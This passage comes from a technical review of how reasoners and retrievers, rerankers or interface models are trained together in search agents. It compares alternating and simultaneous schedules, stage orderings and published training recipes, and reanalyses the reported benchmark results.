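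A trap requires a change to one component that lowers the score with one version of the other component but raises it with another. Only the last row shows this pattern. On NQ, the jointly trained reranker lowered the score by 0.8 points with the original answering model but raised it by 2.7 with the jointly trained one. If this isn't chance, a schedule that tested the reranker only with the original answering model would have rejected a useful change.

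Lawton and colleagues leave open whether their result holds for systems that rerank passages or search several times. There is good reason to doubt that it holds when a reasoner writes its own queries, because the reasoner and retriever can then settle on a poor style of query, as they did in the toy example. This can't happen with a single lookup, where the answering model can't change what the retriever receives. Better training schedules also can't do much about the limits of a single lookup on multi-hop questions. Even after two-phase training, recall@5 on HotpotQA was only 25%.

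## Experiments on training retriever and reasoner inside the interleaved loop

Lawton and colleagues found that training schedules performed almost equally well for a single lookup, but this may not hold in an interleaved system, where the reasoner writes the retriever's queries. In 2026 several groups trained both the retriever and the reasoner, some in turn and some simultaneously. Most compared their schedule with keeping the search component frozen, which tests whether training that component helps but not which schedule is best.

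### Taking turns

*Agentic-R* (Liu, Ma et al., 2026) alternates between training a reasoner and training a dense retriever. Each round first trains the reasoner by the Search-R1 method (PPO, an exact-match reward and three passages per lookup) while the retriever stays frozen. It then freezes the reasoner and uses the reasoner's queries as training data for the retriever. The reasoner starts as the Qwen2.5-7B base model and the retriever as the small E5 model. The training questions come from HotpotQA and TriviaQA, and the documents come from the 2018 Wikipedia snapshot.

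Training the retriever in its turn requires examples of good and bad passages, but nobody has labelled passages for queries the reasoner has just generated. For example, if the reasoner generates the query "When was Citibank founded?", the dataset has an answer to the whole question, "James Madison", but none to this query. The most useful passage contains the year 1812 and may not mention Madison.

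Liu and colleagues therefore retrieve 20 candidate passages for each query and give each passage two scores:

- **Local relevance** measures how well the passage answers the current query. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, reads the whole trajectory and the correct final answer, and works out what the answer to this query should have been. It then compares all 20 passages and scores each from 0 to 100. If it can't infer a reliable answer to the query, it scores the passages without one.
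- **Final correctness** measures where the passage leads. The reasoner continues the trajectory with that passage as the search result, and the passage scores 1 if the final answer is an exact match and 0 otherwise.

The passages are then ranked by final correctness, with local relevance breaking ties. The top passage becomes the positive example if its final correctness is 1 and its local relevance is at least 60. If no passage meets both conditions, the query is dropped. Fifteen lower-ranked passages serve as negative examples, along with passages from other queries in the batch.

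The local relevance and final correctness scores make up for each other's weaknesses. A passage on Citibank's founding that also names the bank's first president could be highly relevant and still mislead the reasoner, which final correctness would detect. A useless passage can score 1 on final correctness if the reasoner recovers with a later search or answers from memory, so local relevance is needed to identify it. After one round, average exact match over the seven test sets was 42.3% with both scores, 41.1% without final correctness and 40.6% without local relevance. The untrained retriever scored 39.6%, so feedback from final answers alone added only about 1 point. The rest of the gain depended on the larger model's judgments.

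The retriever takes the user's original question as input alongside the current query. One HotpotQA question asks who founded the honky-tonk bar at the center of John Travolta's third major film role. With both retrievers, the reasoner first searched for Travolta's third major role. E5 returned a general biography, and the reasoner guessed the wrong film and gave the wrong founder. The trained retriever returned the article on *Urban Cowboy*, which describes a honky-tonk named Gilley's Club, and a second search found its founder, Mickey Gilley. The word "honky-tonk" was in the question but not in the query, so including the question may have helped. Leaving the question out lowered the average score by 0.7 points. Keeping it but adding all the earlier queries lowered the score by the same amount, probably because the reasoner's queries are already complete and the older ones add noise.

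Average exact match rose with each turn:

| Reasoner | Retriever | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|
| First round | Untrained E5 | 39.64% |
| First round | First round | 42.26% |
| Second round | First round | 44.14% |
| Second round | Second round | 45.00% |

A third round lowered the score slightly, so Liu and colleagues stopped at two and concluded that the process had converged.

The retriever's second round of training may have added very little. Without the tiny Bamboogle set, the gain from that round falls from 0.9 points to 0.5. Liu and colleagues also paired the first-round and second-round retrievers with two reasoners from other groups. With R1-Searcher, the second-round retriever was 1.2 points better, but only 0.3 points better without Bamboogle. With SimpleDeepSearcher, both retrievers averaged 39.43%.

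The retriever's first round of training was more useful, and it also helped a reasoner that the retriever hadn't trained with. SimpleDeepSearcher scored 37.2% with E5 and 2.3 points more with the first-round retriever. By contrast, the second-round reasoner scored 41.8% both with untrained E5 and with a retriever trained for single lookups on the same two question sets, using REPLUG's method. This suggests that a retriever for interleaved search should learn from the reasoner's queries, although the two trained retrievers also differed in how their training passages were scored.

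Alternating also limits the time spent rebuilding the index. If one encoder embeds both queries and passages, as in the original E5, two rounds require only two rebuilds, which would take under seven processor-hours at the speed Salemi and colleagues measured.

### How far the two parts adapted to each other

The first reasoner trained with E5 and the second with the first trained retriever. If each reasoner had specialised in its own retriever, swapping the retrievers should cost extra. Liu and colleagues don't make this comparison, but their tables contain the four scores it requires:

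| | Untrained E5 | First trained retriever | Gain from the retriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reasoner | 39.64 | 42.26 | +2.62 |
| Second reasoner | 41.74 | 44.14 | +2.40 |
| Gain from the reasoner | +2.10 | +1.88 | |

Changing only the retriever adds 2.62 points, and changing only the reasoner adds 2.10. Changing both adds 4.50, close to the sum of 4.72, which suggests that the two parts had hardly specialised to each other. This fits the experiment in which Jin and colleagues gave trained reasoners each other's search engines and saw little sign of specialisation.

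Bamboogle affects this result too. On that set, the trained retriever added 7.2 points with the first reasoner and 0.8 with the second, a difference of eight questions. On the six larger sets, the separate gains are 1.85 and 1.24 points, which sum to 3.09, while changing both parts adds 3.91. About a fifth of the improvement would then come from the match between the parts. On TriviaQA, for example, the trained retriever added 1.5 points with the first reasoner and 3.9 with the second. The parts may therefore have adapted to each other somewhat. But with or without Bamboogle, each improvement helped with both versions of the other part, so there was no trap like the one in the toy case.

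It is less clear why the second reasoner was better. It beat the first by 2.1 points even with E5, which it hadn't trained with. Liu and colleagues argue that a better retriever makes reinforcement learning more effective, but the second reasoner may also just have had more training. Each reasoner turn lasts 500 PPO steps, and the method description doesn't specify whether the second reasoner continued from the first or started again from the base model. If it continued, it had up to 1,000 steps of training to the first reasoner's 500. With E5, it scored 5.4 points higher than the first on HotpotQA, one of its training sets, and 2.0 points lower on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which it wasn't trained on. Extra training on the same questions might produce that pattern, but the gain on TriviaQA, the other training set, was only 0.4.

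If the second reasoner's training did start again, the difference between the two reasoners could be ordinary variation between runs. Jin and colleagues trained the same base model with PPO, E5 and the same Wikipedia snapshot, and their reasoner averaged 43.1%, 3.5 points above Liu and colleagues' first reasoner. Jin and colleagues used different training questions, from NQ and HotpotQA, but Liu and colleagues' first reasoner may have been unusually weak. A second 500-step training turn with E5 still in place would show how much of the gain came from the retriever.

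### Learning at the same time

*CoSearch* (Zeng, Collins and colleagues, 2026) trains a reasoner and a reranker simultaneously. For each query, a frozen E5 retriever fetches 50 passages. The reranker, a seven-billion-parameter language model, receives them with the user's question and the current query, then writes a short analysis and an ordered list of five passages for the reasoner. Freezing E5 keeps the index from going out of date, but it also means the reranker can't help if the right passage is missing from the 50.

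Before building the system, Zeng and colleagues estimated the possible gain from better ranking. They moved every candidate passage that contained the correct final answer to the top of the list, and left the order unchanged if none did. With this perfect ranking, average F1 rose from 54.6 to 62.6 for a seven-billion-parameter reasoner and from 44.0 to 55.8 for a three-billion-parameter one.

These figures aren't a strict upper limit, because the test doesn't improve ranking for intermediate lookups such as the one for Citibank's founding year. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the trained system scored slightly higher than perfect ranking, at 58.7 against 58.4. The test can also reveal the answer, because if five or more candidates contain the correct name, the reasoner sees only passages that mention it, and the repetition is a clue. Improving ranking without access to the answer could therefore help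 less than the test suggests.

#### Comparing like with like

The reasoner and the reranker both learn with GRPO. The reasoner makes eight attempts at each question, but these soon contain different queries, so they don't give the reranker a group of rankings for the same query to compare. Sampling several rankings for every query would take far too much compute, because each ranking changes what the reasoner reads and asks next. With eight attempts, three searches in each and eight rankings per search, one question would require 8 × 8³ = 4,096 complete runs.

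Zeng and colleagues instead group similar queries from the eight existing trajectories. A query joins a group if its word-overlap F1 with the group's first query is at least 0.8. "Citibank founding year" and "founding year of Citibank" share three words, so their F1 is 2 × 3 ÷ (3 + 4) = 0.86 and they are in the same group. "When was Citibank founded" asks for the same fact but shares only one word with the first query, so it starts a new group. The update excludes groups with fewer than three queries.

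Grouping by word overlap can also put queries about different things together. One of the paper's examples contains queries about who operates the embassy of Northern Cyprus in Istanbul, in Samsun and in Kemerhisar. The queries differ in one word out of seven, so they form a single group, and GRPO compares rankings of passages about three different places.

The reranker's reward combines the quality of its ranking with the F1 of the reasoner's final answer. The ranking score is the average of three checks: whether a passage containing the answer ranks first, in the top three and in the top five. The answer's F1 counts only if the ranking score is above 0.5, or if none of the candidate passages contains the answer.

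| Highest-placed passage that contains the answer | Ranking score | Reranker's reward |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 + F1 of the final answer |
| Second or third | 2/3 | 2/3 + F1 of the final answer |
| Fourth or fifth | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Among the 50 candidates but not selected | 0 | 0 |
| Not among the candidates | – | F1 of the final answer |

This stops a lucky answer from rewarding a poor ranking. The method in the last row lets the reranker learn from intermediate lookups, but only indirectly. If the reranker puts the passage about 1812 first and the reasoner later fails for another reason, the reranker still gets little or no reward.

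#### What simultaneous training added

The main comparison gives average F1 over the seven test sets:

| Search component | Reasoner with 7 billion parameters | Reasoner with 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| E5 without a reranker | 54.6 | 44.0 |
| Reranker trained beforehand, then frozen | 55.3 | 46.0 |
| Reranker trained with the reasoner | 56.8 | 47.1 |
| Perfect ranking | 62.6 | 55.8 |

For both reasoners, CoSearch closed roughly a quarter of the gap between E5's ranking and a perfect ranking. With the larger reasoner, it beat the frozen reranker on every test set, and its average lead was 1.5 points with or without Bamboogle.

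Zeng and colleagues also state that the larger system improves on all the baselines on all seven tests, but in their table Search-R1 scored 53.9 on PopQA and CoSearch 52.7. With the smaller reasoner, the frozen reranker was also slightly ahead on MuSiQue, at 19.5 against 19.3.

The frozen reranker is a useful baseline, but it differs from CoSearch's in training data as well as schedule. It was trained on about 92,000 queries from NQ and MS MARCO, a set of search-engine queries, and never on the reasoner's own queries. The 1.5-point lead could come from training the reranker and reasoner together, or just from training the reranker on the reasoner's queries. Testing a reranker that was trained on a finished reasoner's queries and then frozen would separate these explanations.

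In one variant of the system, the reranker's reward left out the final answer. F1 was 56.0, so about half of the lead over the frozen reranker remained. This reranker needs the reasoner's queries but no feedback from its answers, so it could in principle learn from stored queries in a separate stage. In another variant, the reward left out the ranking score, and F1 fell to 55.2, about the same as with the frozen reranker.

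Simultaneous training also failed to help without careful grouping. Treating all queries for a question as one group gave an F1 of 54.9, below the frozen reranker's 55.3. Using one model as both reasoner and reranker gave 55.9, and Zeng and colleagues attribute this result to conflicting gradients. Training collapsed with a three-billion-parameter reranker because it couldn't reliably write a valid ordering of 50 passages.

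CoSearch made 1.67 searches per question, compared with 2.62 for the version with the frozen reranker. With three passages per search, it scored 56.1, slightly above the 55.9 that the frozen-reranker version scored with ten. But each search requires a large model to read 50 passages, or about 5,000 words, before the reasoner receives any.

A whole system can also improve while one of its parts gets worse. *Visual Parallel Search* (2026) describes a main agent that searches high-resolution images and a tile reader that inspects individual tiles. Both roles share one set of weights and learn together by reinforcement learning. Replacing each role with its earlier, imitation-trained version showed that the tile reader had gained 1.4 points, with a 95% interval that included zero. The jointly trained main agent scored 3.9 points lower than its earlier version when both used the new tile reader.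 It also made about twice as many tool calls and more often ran out of turns or space. These results come from a single training run on image search, but the same swap in CoSearch would show which part produced its gain.

### Judging progress while learning to search

The partner that learns with the reasoner doesn't have to be a retriever. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, keep E5 frozen and train one model to do two jobs, searching and judging how useful each search was. After each search, the model tries to answer the question using only what it has found so far. The program scores that trial answer, and the search earns

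reward = α × (score after the search − score before it)

with α set to 0.5. The final answer earns the usual outcome reward. The trial answers are training examples too, each with its own score as the reward, so the model gets better at judging while it learns to search.

Suppose the model can't name the president before searching, so its trial answer scores 0. It then finds the year 1812 and remembers who was president that year, and its new trial answer, "James Madison", scores 1. The first search receives a credit of 0.5, even if a poor second query leads to a wrong final answer. But if the model doesn't know who was president in 1812, the first search receives no credit under this method either.

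Zhang and colleagues compared the co-trained judge with several judges that didn't learn. The table gives F1 scores, and its last column is the average of the other three.

| Judge of each search | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learns with the reasoner | 60.6 | 59.7 | 30.7 | 50.3 |
| Current reasoner, without training as a judge | 57.2 | 57.8 | 27.5 | 47.5 |
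| Frozen Qwen, 7 billion parameters | 57.7 | 57.9 | 27.9 | 47.8 |
| Frozen GPT-4o | 57.4 | 58.8 | 28.2 | 48.1 |
| Learns with the reasoner, but searches earn no reward | 58.8 | 58.6 | 27.6 | 48.4 |
| None, outcome reward only | 58.4 | 58.0 | 28.8 | 48.4 |

Rewarding individual searches and training the judge added about two points together, but neither helped alone. Search rewards from an untrained or frozen judge gave slightly lower averages than the outcome reward, and training the judge without using its scores made no difference. The two changes depend on each other much more than in Agentic-R, where improving each part helped by itself. Someone who added the search rewards first, with a frozen judge, would have seen no benefit and might have abandoned them.

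Zhang and colleagues conclude that the judge has to adapt as the reasoner changes, and that using a bigger model can't replace this. But GPT-4o may have done poorly as the judge for a simpler reason, which is that it can answer many of these questions from memory. Its trial answer may already be right before any search. The search then can't raise the score, so it gets no credit even if the smaller reasoner needed it.

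The size of the effect is uncertain. The full system scores 58.1 on 2WikiMultiHopQA in the paper's main results but 59.7 in the comparison above. At 58.1, it would trail frozen GPT-4o on that set but still have the highest average. OASES tests only simultaneous training, so a judge trained in alternating turns might have worked just as well.

### How often to switch

*Neos* (He, Hong and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing how often to switch turns. It answers questions that require searching the web for both text and images. Its search engines stay fixed, but a nine-billion-parameter interface model sits between them and the reasoner. When the reasoner opens a page with a stated goal, the interface model extracts the relevant evidence. It also sorts and checks images. Its role is much the same as that of Search-o1's Reason-in-Documents step, but it can be trained.

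The reasoner learns by reinforcement learning. After every ten reasoner updates, the interface model is trained to imitate a selection of its own recent responses. The selection includes every response from successful trajectories, but only those responses from failed trajectories that came at steps another language model judged useful. The nine-billion-parameter reasoner had about 40 updates, so the interface model had only about four rounds of training.

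He and colleagues compared alternating training with two runs that kept the interface frozen. All three runs started from the same imitation-trained reasoner and updated it the same number of times. The scores are percentages of correct answers, and the averages are calculated from them.

| Reasoner | Interface | MMSearch-Plus | BrowseComp-V³ | VDR-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | Original | 42.8 | 33.7 | 28.0 | 34.8 |
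| Imitation only | Adapted | 44.7 | 35.3 | 30.2 | 36.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Original, frozen | 45.8 | 35.7 | 28.2 | 36.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | Adapted, frozen | 46.9 | 36.3 | 30.4 | 37.9 |
| Reinforcement learning | Learns in alternating turns | 47.6 | 37.0 | 31.4 | 38.7 |

The adapted interface is the final one from the alternating run, so a reasoner trained with it frozen has the best available interface throughout. Alternating training still scored higher than this demanding baseline on all three test sets, by 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0 points. But the sets have 311, 300 and 500 questions, so the total advantage is about nine correct answers out of 1,111, which chance could easily explain. The benefit of having a trained interface at all is better supported, since it appears with both versions of the reasoner.

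He and colleagues also varied the number of reasoner updates between interface updates. When the interface changed often, scores on another test set, BrowseComp-VL, fluctuated during training and sometimes fell. Longer intervals made training steadier, though the final gains didn't consistently increase with the interval. Very short intervals resemble simultaneous training, so this is some evidence against changing the reasoner and interface too quickly. However, short intervals leave fewer new examples for each interface update, which could cause instability by itself.

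Neos also provides evidence on the other kind of staging, in which the reasoner learns its skills one after another. Its reasoner first learned to imitate 2,898 example trajectories from a stronger model, then trained by reinforcement learning on 2,572 questions. He et al. pooled the questions from both stages and trained one reasoner on them by imitation alone and another by reinforcement learning alone. Averaged over BrowseComp-VL, MMSearch-Plus and FVQA, imitation alone scored 62.8%, reinforcement learning alone 63.0% and the two stages in sequence 64.7%. This comparison is better controlled than the earlier studies of imitation, because leaving out a stage didn't also remove its questions. The amount of computation still differed, and the reasoner trained only by reinforcement learning never saw the stronger model's examples.

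### Which part should go first

*BRIDGE* (2026) tests whether to train the retriever or the reasoner first. It starts with a reasoner that has already learned to search by reinforcement learning. One schedule trains the retriever and then continues training the reasoner, while the other reverses the order. The paper concludes that the retriever should adapt first, so that the reasoner can learn with useful passages.

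The reasoner had already been trained before either schedule began, so the full preferred sequence is reasoner, retriever, reasoner. The result therefore doesn't show that a retriever should be trained before the reasoner has any search skill, when the retriever would have few sensible queries to learn from. Agentic-R also trains the reasoner, then the retriever, then the reasoner again, before returning to the retriever.

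*BRIDGE* then goes beyond a fixed order and treats the retriever's training as a problem inside the reasoner's:

maximise J(θ, η*(θ)), where η*(θ) is the best retriever for reasoner θ

Here θ stands for the reasoner's parameters, η for the retriever's, and J for the expected outcome reward. Ordinary alternating training updates the reasoner as if the retriever were fixed, whereas this formulation trains the reasoner to perform well with a retriever that has adapted to it. The retriever keeps learning as the reasoner changes, so the method is closer to continuous alternation than to two separate stages.

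*EviDARL* (Li, Gan and colleagues, 2026) makes the opposite choice for questions about collections of tables. One model writes a program that extracts evidence from the tables, and a second model reads the evidence and answers. *EviDARL* first trains both models by imitation, then alternates reinforcement learning between them, starting with the answering model. The answering model goes first because the evidence model's reward depends on whether the answering model succeeds, and that reward is misleading if the answering model can't use good evidence.

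These two choices needn't conflict, because in both systems the first part to learn by reinforcement learning is the one whose behavior supplies the other's training signal. Agentic-R also begins with the reasoner, since its retriever learns from the reasoner's queries and final answers. *Critic-R* (2026) goes further: it takes a finished Search-R1 reasoner and, without training it further, offers a way to train the retriever on feedback from the search loop.

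Li and colleagues state that updating their two models simultaneously makes training unstable, but they don't compare against a simultaneous run. On MMQA, a test of questions that span several tables, the two models reached 57.3% exact match after imitation learning and 67.8% after alternating reinforcement learning. A single model that did both jobs, trained with comparable rewards, reached 60.7%. The two-model system's higher score could come from having separate models, from alternating their updates, or from both. Li and colleagues also note that alternating doesn't guarantee convergence.

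### The missing comparison

No published study appears to compare alternating with simultaneous training of a reasoner and a retriever at equal cost in an interleaved system. Agentic-R and CoSearch use the two schedules on the same seven test sets, but they differ in almost everything else:

| | Agentic-R | CoSearch |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule | Alternating, two rounds | Simultaneous |
| Search component that learns | Small dense retriever | Reranker with 7 billion parameters |
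| Starting reasoner | Qwen2.5-7B base model | Qwen2.5-7B, instruction-tuned |
| Training questions | HotpotQA, TriviaQA | NQ, HotpotQA, MuSiQue, 2WikiMultiHopQA |
| Passages per lookup | 3 | 5 |
| Score | Exact match | F1 |

Their compute requirements are also hard to compare. Agentic-R's reasoner generates 512 trajectories in each of 500 steps, or about 256,000 per round. CoSearch generates eight trajectories for each of 51,200 questions, or about 410,000 in total. But Agentic-R also continues a trajectory from each of 20 passages for every training query and uses a 72-billion-parameter model to score those passages. CoSearch runs its large reranker at every search, during both training and use.

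CoSearch would be a good starting point for a fair test because it could switch to alternating training by freezing the reasoner and reranker in turn, while keeping the same models, questions and rewards. It is harder to decide whether to match the number of trajectories or the number of updates. Each trajectory provides an update for both parts in simultaneous training but for only one in plain alternating training, so with the same number of trajectories, alternating training gives each part about half as many updates. Matching the updates would require about twice as many trajectories. Neos avoids much of this extra sampling by recording the interface model's responses during the reasoner's turn and training on them later. Those responses come from slightly older versions of the reasoner, which matters less for imitation than it would for reinforcement learning.

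## What released systems and surveys show about common practice

Several companies and universities have published the training recipes of their research agents, interleaved systems that may search the web dozens of times before they answer. Most of these recipes train the reasoner in stages, and the best-documented ones leave the search engine unchanged. The recipes show what capable teams chose to do, but they are only observational evidence, because teams seldom build a second large system that differs only in the order of training.

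### Mid-training, imitation and reinforcement learning

Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch has 30.5 billion parameters, of which 3.3 billion are active for any one token. *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes four steps:

1. Mid-training continues ordinary next-token prediction on a large body of synthetic text about planning a search, reasoning over results and choosing between actions. It starts with a limit of 32,000 tokens and then moves to 128,000.
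2. An imitation stage uses complete trajectories from strong open models, after rejection sampling. The shorter trajectories again come first.
3. Reinforcement learning uses only an outcome reward. There is no format reward, because the imitation stage has already taught the format.
4. The developers average the parameters of several variants of the model.

The Tongyi team argue that ordinary web text contains few examples of research. They say a model that skips mid-training has to learn to act as an agent and to follow instructions at the same time, and that these goals can conflict. They didn't test this by leaving out a stage.

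Some training stages must come in a fixed order because later stages use what earlier ones produce. Before reinforcement learning, Tongyi's imitation-trained model attempts every question several times. The team then drops the questions it always or never gets right, because they would give GRPO nothing to learn from.

The company MiroMind added a training stage between versions of MiroThinker. *MiroThinker* (2025) describes imitation, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning. DPO learns from pairs of better and worse trajectories, with the same loss as AceSearcher's second stage. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026) adds mid-training before these three stages. Each mid-training example covers one turn, either a first plan and query or an improved version of a later step. Questions that weaker agents can solve are used in the early stages and harder ones in reinforcement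 learning, so the difficulty changes along with the training method, as it did in R1-Searcher.

MiroMind credits mid-training with much of the improvement over version 1.5. At the same size, the new model scored 16.7% better on average over five test sets and needed 43% fewer rounds of interaction. But this compares two releases, not the same release with and without mid-training, so other changes could explain part of the gain.

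### What imitation added to DR Tulu

A better test of a stage comes from Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *DR Tulu*. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to write long reports with citations. Such reports have no single right answer, so the reward comes from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. A language model marks each criterion 0, 0.5 or 1, and the score is

score = Σ (weight × mark) ÷ Σ (positive weights)

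Faults have negative weights. For example, a report that fully meets a criterion of weight 3, half meets one of weight 2 and has a fault of weight −1 scores (3 + 1 − 1) ÷ 5 = 0.6. During training, a language model compares the reasoner's latest reports and adds criteria that separate good reports from bad. The standard of judgment changes with the reasoner, as in OASES, but here only the criteria change and the judging model stays frozen. Leaving out the new criteria lowered the average by up to 2 points.

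Over four sets of research tasks, the untrained model averaged 31.9 with the search tools. It reached 53.9 after imitating 16,000 trajectories that GPT-5 generated, and 65.6 after reinforcement learning. Shao and colleagues also started reinforcement learning without any imitation. This run improved greatly on the untrained model but stayed below a run that first imitated 5% of the examples, or about 800. A run that first imitated all the examples did better still.

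All these runs used the same reinforcement learning data and settings, so this comparison is better controlled than those in most of the small-scale studies of imitation before reinforcement learning. Like AceSearcher's comparison, though, it doesn't isolate the effect of training order, because no run mixed the imitation examples into reinforcement learning from the start.

Training length also matters. Reinforcement learning added 5.7 points in its first 1,000 steps and another 6.0 by the end, and some test scores that looked flat early rose later. A short trial of two schedules could therefore make the worse one look better.

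Newer agents mostly follow the same pattern. *HyWe* (2026) summarizes eight open search agents, of which at least four went through mid-training and one learned by imitation alone. *AREX* (2026) splits mid-training into two parts. The first builds the separate skills of research, and the second concentrates on the few steps that decide a search's outcome, such as changing direction after rejecting a wrong hypothesis. *Glasseek* (2026) comes with the data and code for its imitation and reinforcement learning stages, so other groups could test a different order.

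### Kimi's changing recipes

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-Researcher* (2025) is the main exception to the practice of training by imitation first. Its developers started from an internal Kimi model and trained it almost entirely by reinforcement learning. Its score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert-level questions, rose from 8.6% to 26.9%. The developers say they avoided imitation because good examples of long research tasks are hard to produce, and because a model trained on examples made with one version of a tool learns habits that may not suit the next version.

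Kimi-Researcher's reward also favors short trajectories. Step i of a correct trajectory with T steps earns

reward = r × γ^(T − i)

where r is the outcome reward and γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ were 0.95, the first step would earn 0.81 in a five-step trajectory and 0.38 in a twenty-step one.

The result shows that a research agent can learn without an imitation stage of its own. Imitation might still have helped, because Moonshot AI published no comparison with an imitation-first version. The starting model may also have learned some of the needed skills in earlier training, whereas Tongyi DeepResearch started from a base model.

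Moonshot AI's later models are more general, and their recipes differ. *Kimi K2* (2025) describes several post-training stages, including one that uses reinforcement learning to teach many skills together. Kimi K3, from July 2026, seems to use another design. According to *Kimi K3 — Research Notes & Open-Source Capability Inventory*, an outside summary of its technical report, training starts with imitation. Reinforcement learning then produces nine specialists for different domains and levels of effort, and a final model learns from several of them. Skills are therefore trained separately and then combined, rather than taught one after another or all at once. Moonshot has used three arrangements in about a year, which suggests that there is no settled practice.

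### Tests of a single stage or schedule

Developers sometimes test part of a recipe. *Youtu-LLM* (2025) compares models with and without mid-training on agent tasks, using matching post-training for both. Mid-training on 340 billion tokens improved performance by more than 6% overall, and a large part of the gain came within the first 34 billion. The benefit carried over to the finished models. But the model with the extra stage was also trained on 340 billion more tokens, so the result is evidence for the value of the extra data as much as for the value of a separate stage.

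*Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar benefit for coding agents. Mid-training helped both models tested, whichever agent program ran them. Mid-training on records of agents at work gave much larger gains than mid-training on ordinary software-engineering text. Clear gains from reinforcement learning after a strong imitation stage were hard to get, which seems to conflict with DR Tulu's 11.7-point gain. But the coding experiment included only one short run of reinforcement learning, and about half of DR Tulu's gain came after step 1,000. Each coding comparison is also based on a single run, and the researchers warn that differences of one or two points may be noise.

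Two other tests compare schedules directly, and both favor mixing. *ZGCM-1* (2026) describes a model for mathematics and search whose developers tried two schedules for adding agent examples to the imitation stage. Mixing agent and general examples throughout did better in trial runs, and they used that schedule for the final model.

The other test concerns images rather than search. In *Kimi K2.5* (2026), the Kimi Team varied when they introduced images during pre-training but kept the total amounts of text and image data fixed, a control that few of the search experiments have. One model trained on 10% image data from the start, while another trained only on text for the first 80% of training and then on 50% image data. The early mixture scored 65.7 on reading text in images, against 61.5 for the late one, and 45.5 on general knowledge from text, against 43.1. A specialized skill therefore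 doesn't always benefit from its own stage near the end.

The same team found that an imitation stage can hurt performance. Adding image examples to that stage gave much worse results on visual agent tasks than using text examples alone, possibly because good image examples were scarce.

### Why the search engine stays fixed

The table sets out the four best-documented recipes.

| Agent | Training of the reasoner | Search tool | Test of a stage |
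|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Researcher | Reinforcement learning | Moonshot AI's internal search | None published |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | Mid-training, imitation, reinforcement learning, averaging | Google, with a local Wikipedia for trials | None published |
| DR Tulu | Imitation, reinforcement learning | Google and a search engine for scientific papers | Different amounts of imitation |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | Mid-training, imitation, DPO, reinforcement learning | Google-based search | Comparison with an earlier release |

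None of the four includes training for the search tool. MiroThinker's search tool returns titles, web addresses and short snippets. Its developers can't change how the underlying engine ranks pages, so they can't train it at any stage. Moonshot AI might have been able to train its own search tool, but its account of Kimi-Researcher describes training only for the model.

Developers have no access to Google's ranking, but they do control the model that condenses web pages for the reasoner. MiroThinker and DR Tulu both use a small language model to condense long pages before the reasoner reads them. Neos showed that such a model can learn in alternating turns with the reasoner, so alternating training is still possible without access to the ranking.

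Developers also rely on reasoners to handle a change of tools. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) describes an agent trained with dense retrieval over local collections and tested with Google. Shao and colleagues changed DR Tulu's web browser between training and testing, with little effect on its scores. The Tongyi team found that rewards rose similarly on their local Wikipedia and on the live web. These reports fit the earlier finding that interleaved reasoners learn fairly general search habits.

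A reasoning model can benefit from a tool it never trained with. In *Unlocking Long-Horizon Agentic Search with Large-Scale End-to-End RL*, Gao and colleagues trained an agent, ASearcher, with basic search tools, and it scored 58.1 on GAIA, a test for general assistants. It scored 71.8 after they added a tool that summarizes pages and combined the answers from 16 parallel runs. Because they made both changes together, the summaries may account for only a small part of the gain.

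Agents that search with keywords or exact strings have no learned retriever, so developers can train only the reasoner. They can still teach it skills in stages, as Salemi and colleagues did.

Kimi K2.5 keeps a different kind of partner frozen. A coordinating model can divide a task among several helpers that work in parallel, and only the coordinator learns. The Kimi Team chose this design because a wrong final answer doesn't reveal which helper failed, and because they wanted to avoid unstable training. The coordinator's reward is

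reward = λ₁ × (credit for starting helpers) + λ₂ × (share of helpers that finish) + quality of the result

The first term keeps the coordinator from doing everything alone, and the second discourages it from starting helpers that accomplish nothing. Both λ₁ and λ₂ fall to zero during training, which is a gradual form of R1-Searcher's two stages. On broad searches, the coordinator and its helpers reached an F1 of 79.0%, against 72.8% for a single agent. This comparison measures the benefit of having helpers, but not the effect of changing the reward during training.

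### Browsing scores of the leading models

The Tongyi team complained in 2025 that most deep research systems were closed and that outsiders couldn't inspect how they worked, but the systems' scores are public. The table lists results on BrowseComp, the live-web test on which BrowseComp-Plus is based. The scores of Gemini, Claude and GPT come from comparisons that the developers of MiroThinker and Kimi (2026) published.

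| System | BrowseComp | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 43.4% | October 2025 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, several agents in parallel | 58.3% | October 2025 |
| MiroThinker-1.7 | 74.0% | March 2026 |
| Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.9% | March 2026 |
| MiroThinker-H1 | 88.2% | March 2026 |
| Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 | 88.0% | July 2026 |
| OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol | 90.4% | July 2026 |
| Kimi K3 | 91.2% | July 2026 |

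These scores don't show whether Google, Anthropic or OpenAI used an imitation stage, which rewards they used or whether they trained a search engine alongside the model. The scores also depend on more than training. Tongyi DeepResearch gained 15 points when several agents worked on each question and another model combined their reports. MiroThinker-H1 gained 14 points over MiroThinker-1.7 by checking individual steps and the evidence as a whole, which takes much more computation per question.

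Scores on the live web also depend on whether the agent can look up the answers. MiroMind blocks websites that host the test questions with their solutions, and Glasseek's test software blocks outside datasets and local answer files. If one developer blocks such sources more thoroughly than another, their scores aren't comparable.

Agents also differ in how much of their earlier work they keep between searches. Kimi K3 needs all its previous reasoning at every step, and its output can become very unstable if the surrounding software leaves some out. MiroThinker keeps all its thoughts and actions but only the five most recent tool results. Tongyi DeepResearch can replace its history with a running report, and its imitation stage includes examples of this format. A comparison of training orders would have to keep these arrangements the same.

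### How the surveys sort the field

Surveys organize the research more by what a method does than by when each part is trained. Lin and colleagues sort work on reinforcement learning for search by purpose (such as deciding when to search, writing better queries or combining evidence with reasoning), method (including the reward and the learning algorithm) and scope (the whole agent, a single step or one module). They describe a broad shift in the field from prompting to imitation and then to reinforcement learning, but this doesn't imply that one model should go through them in the same order.

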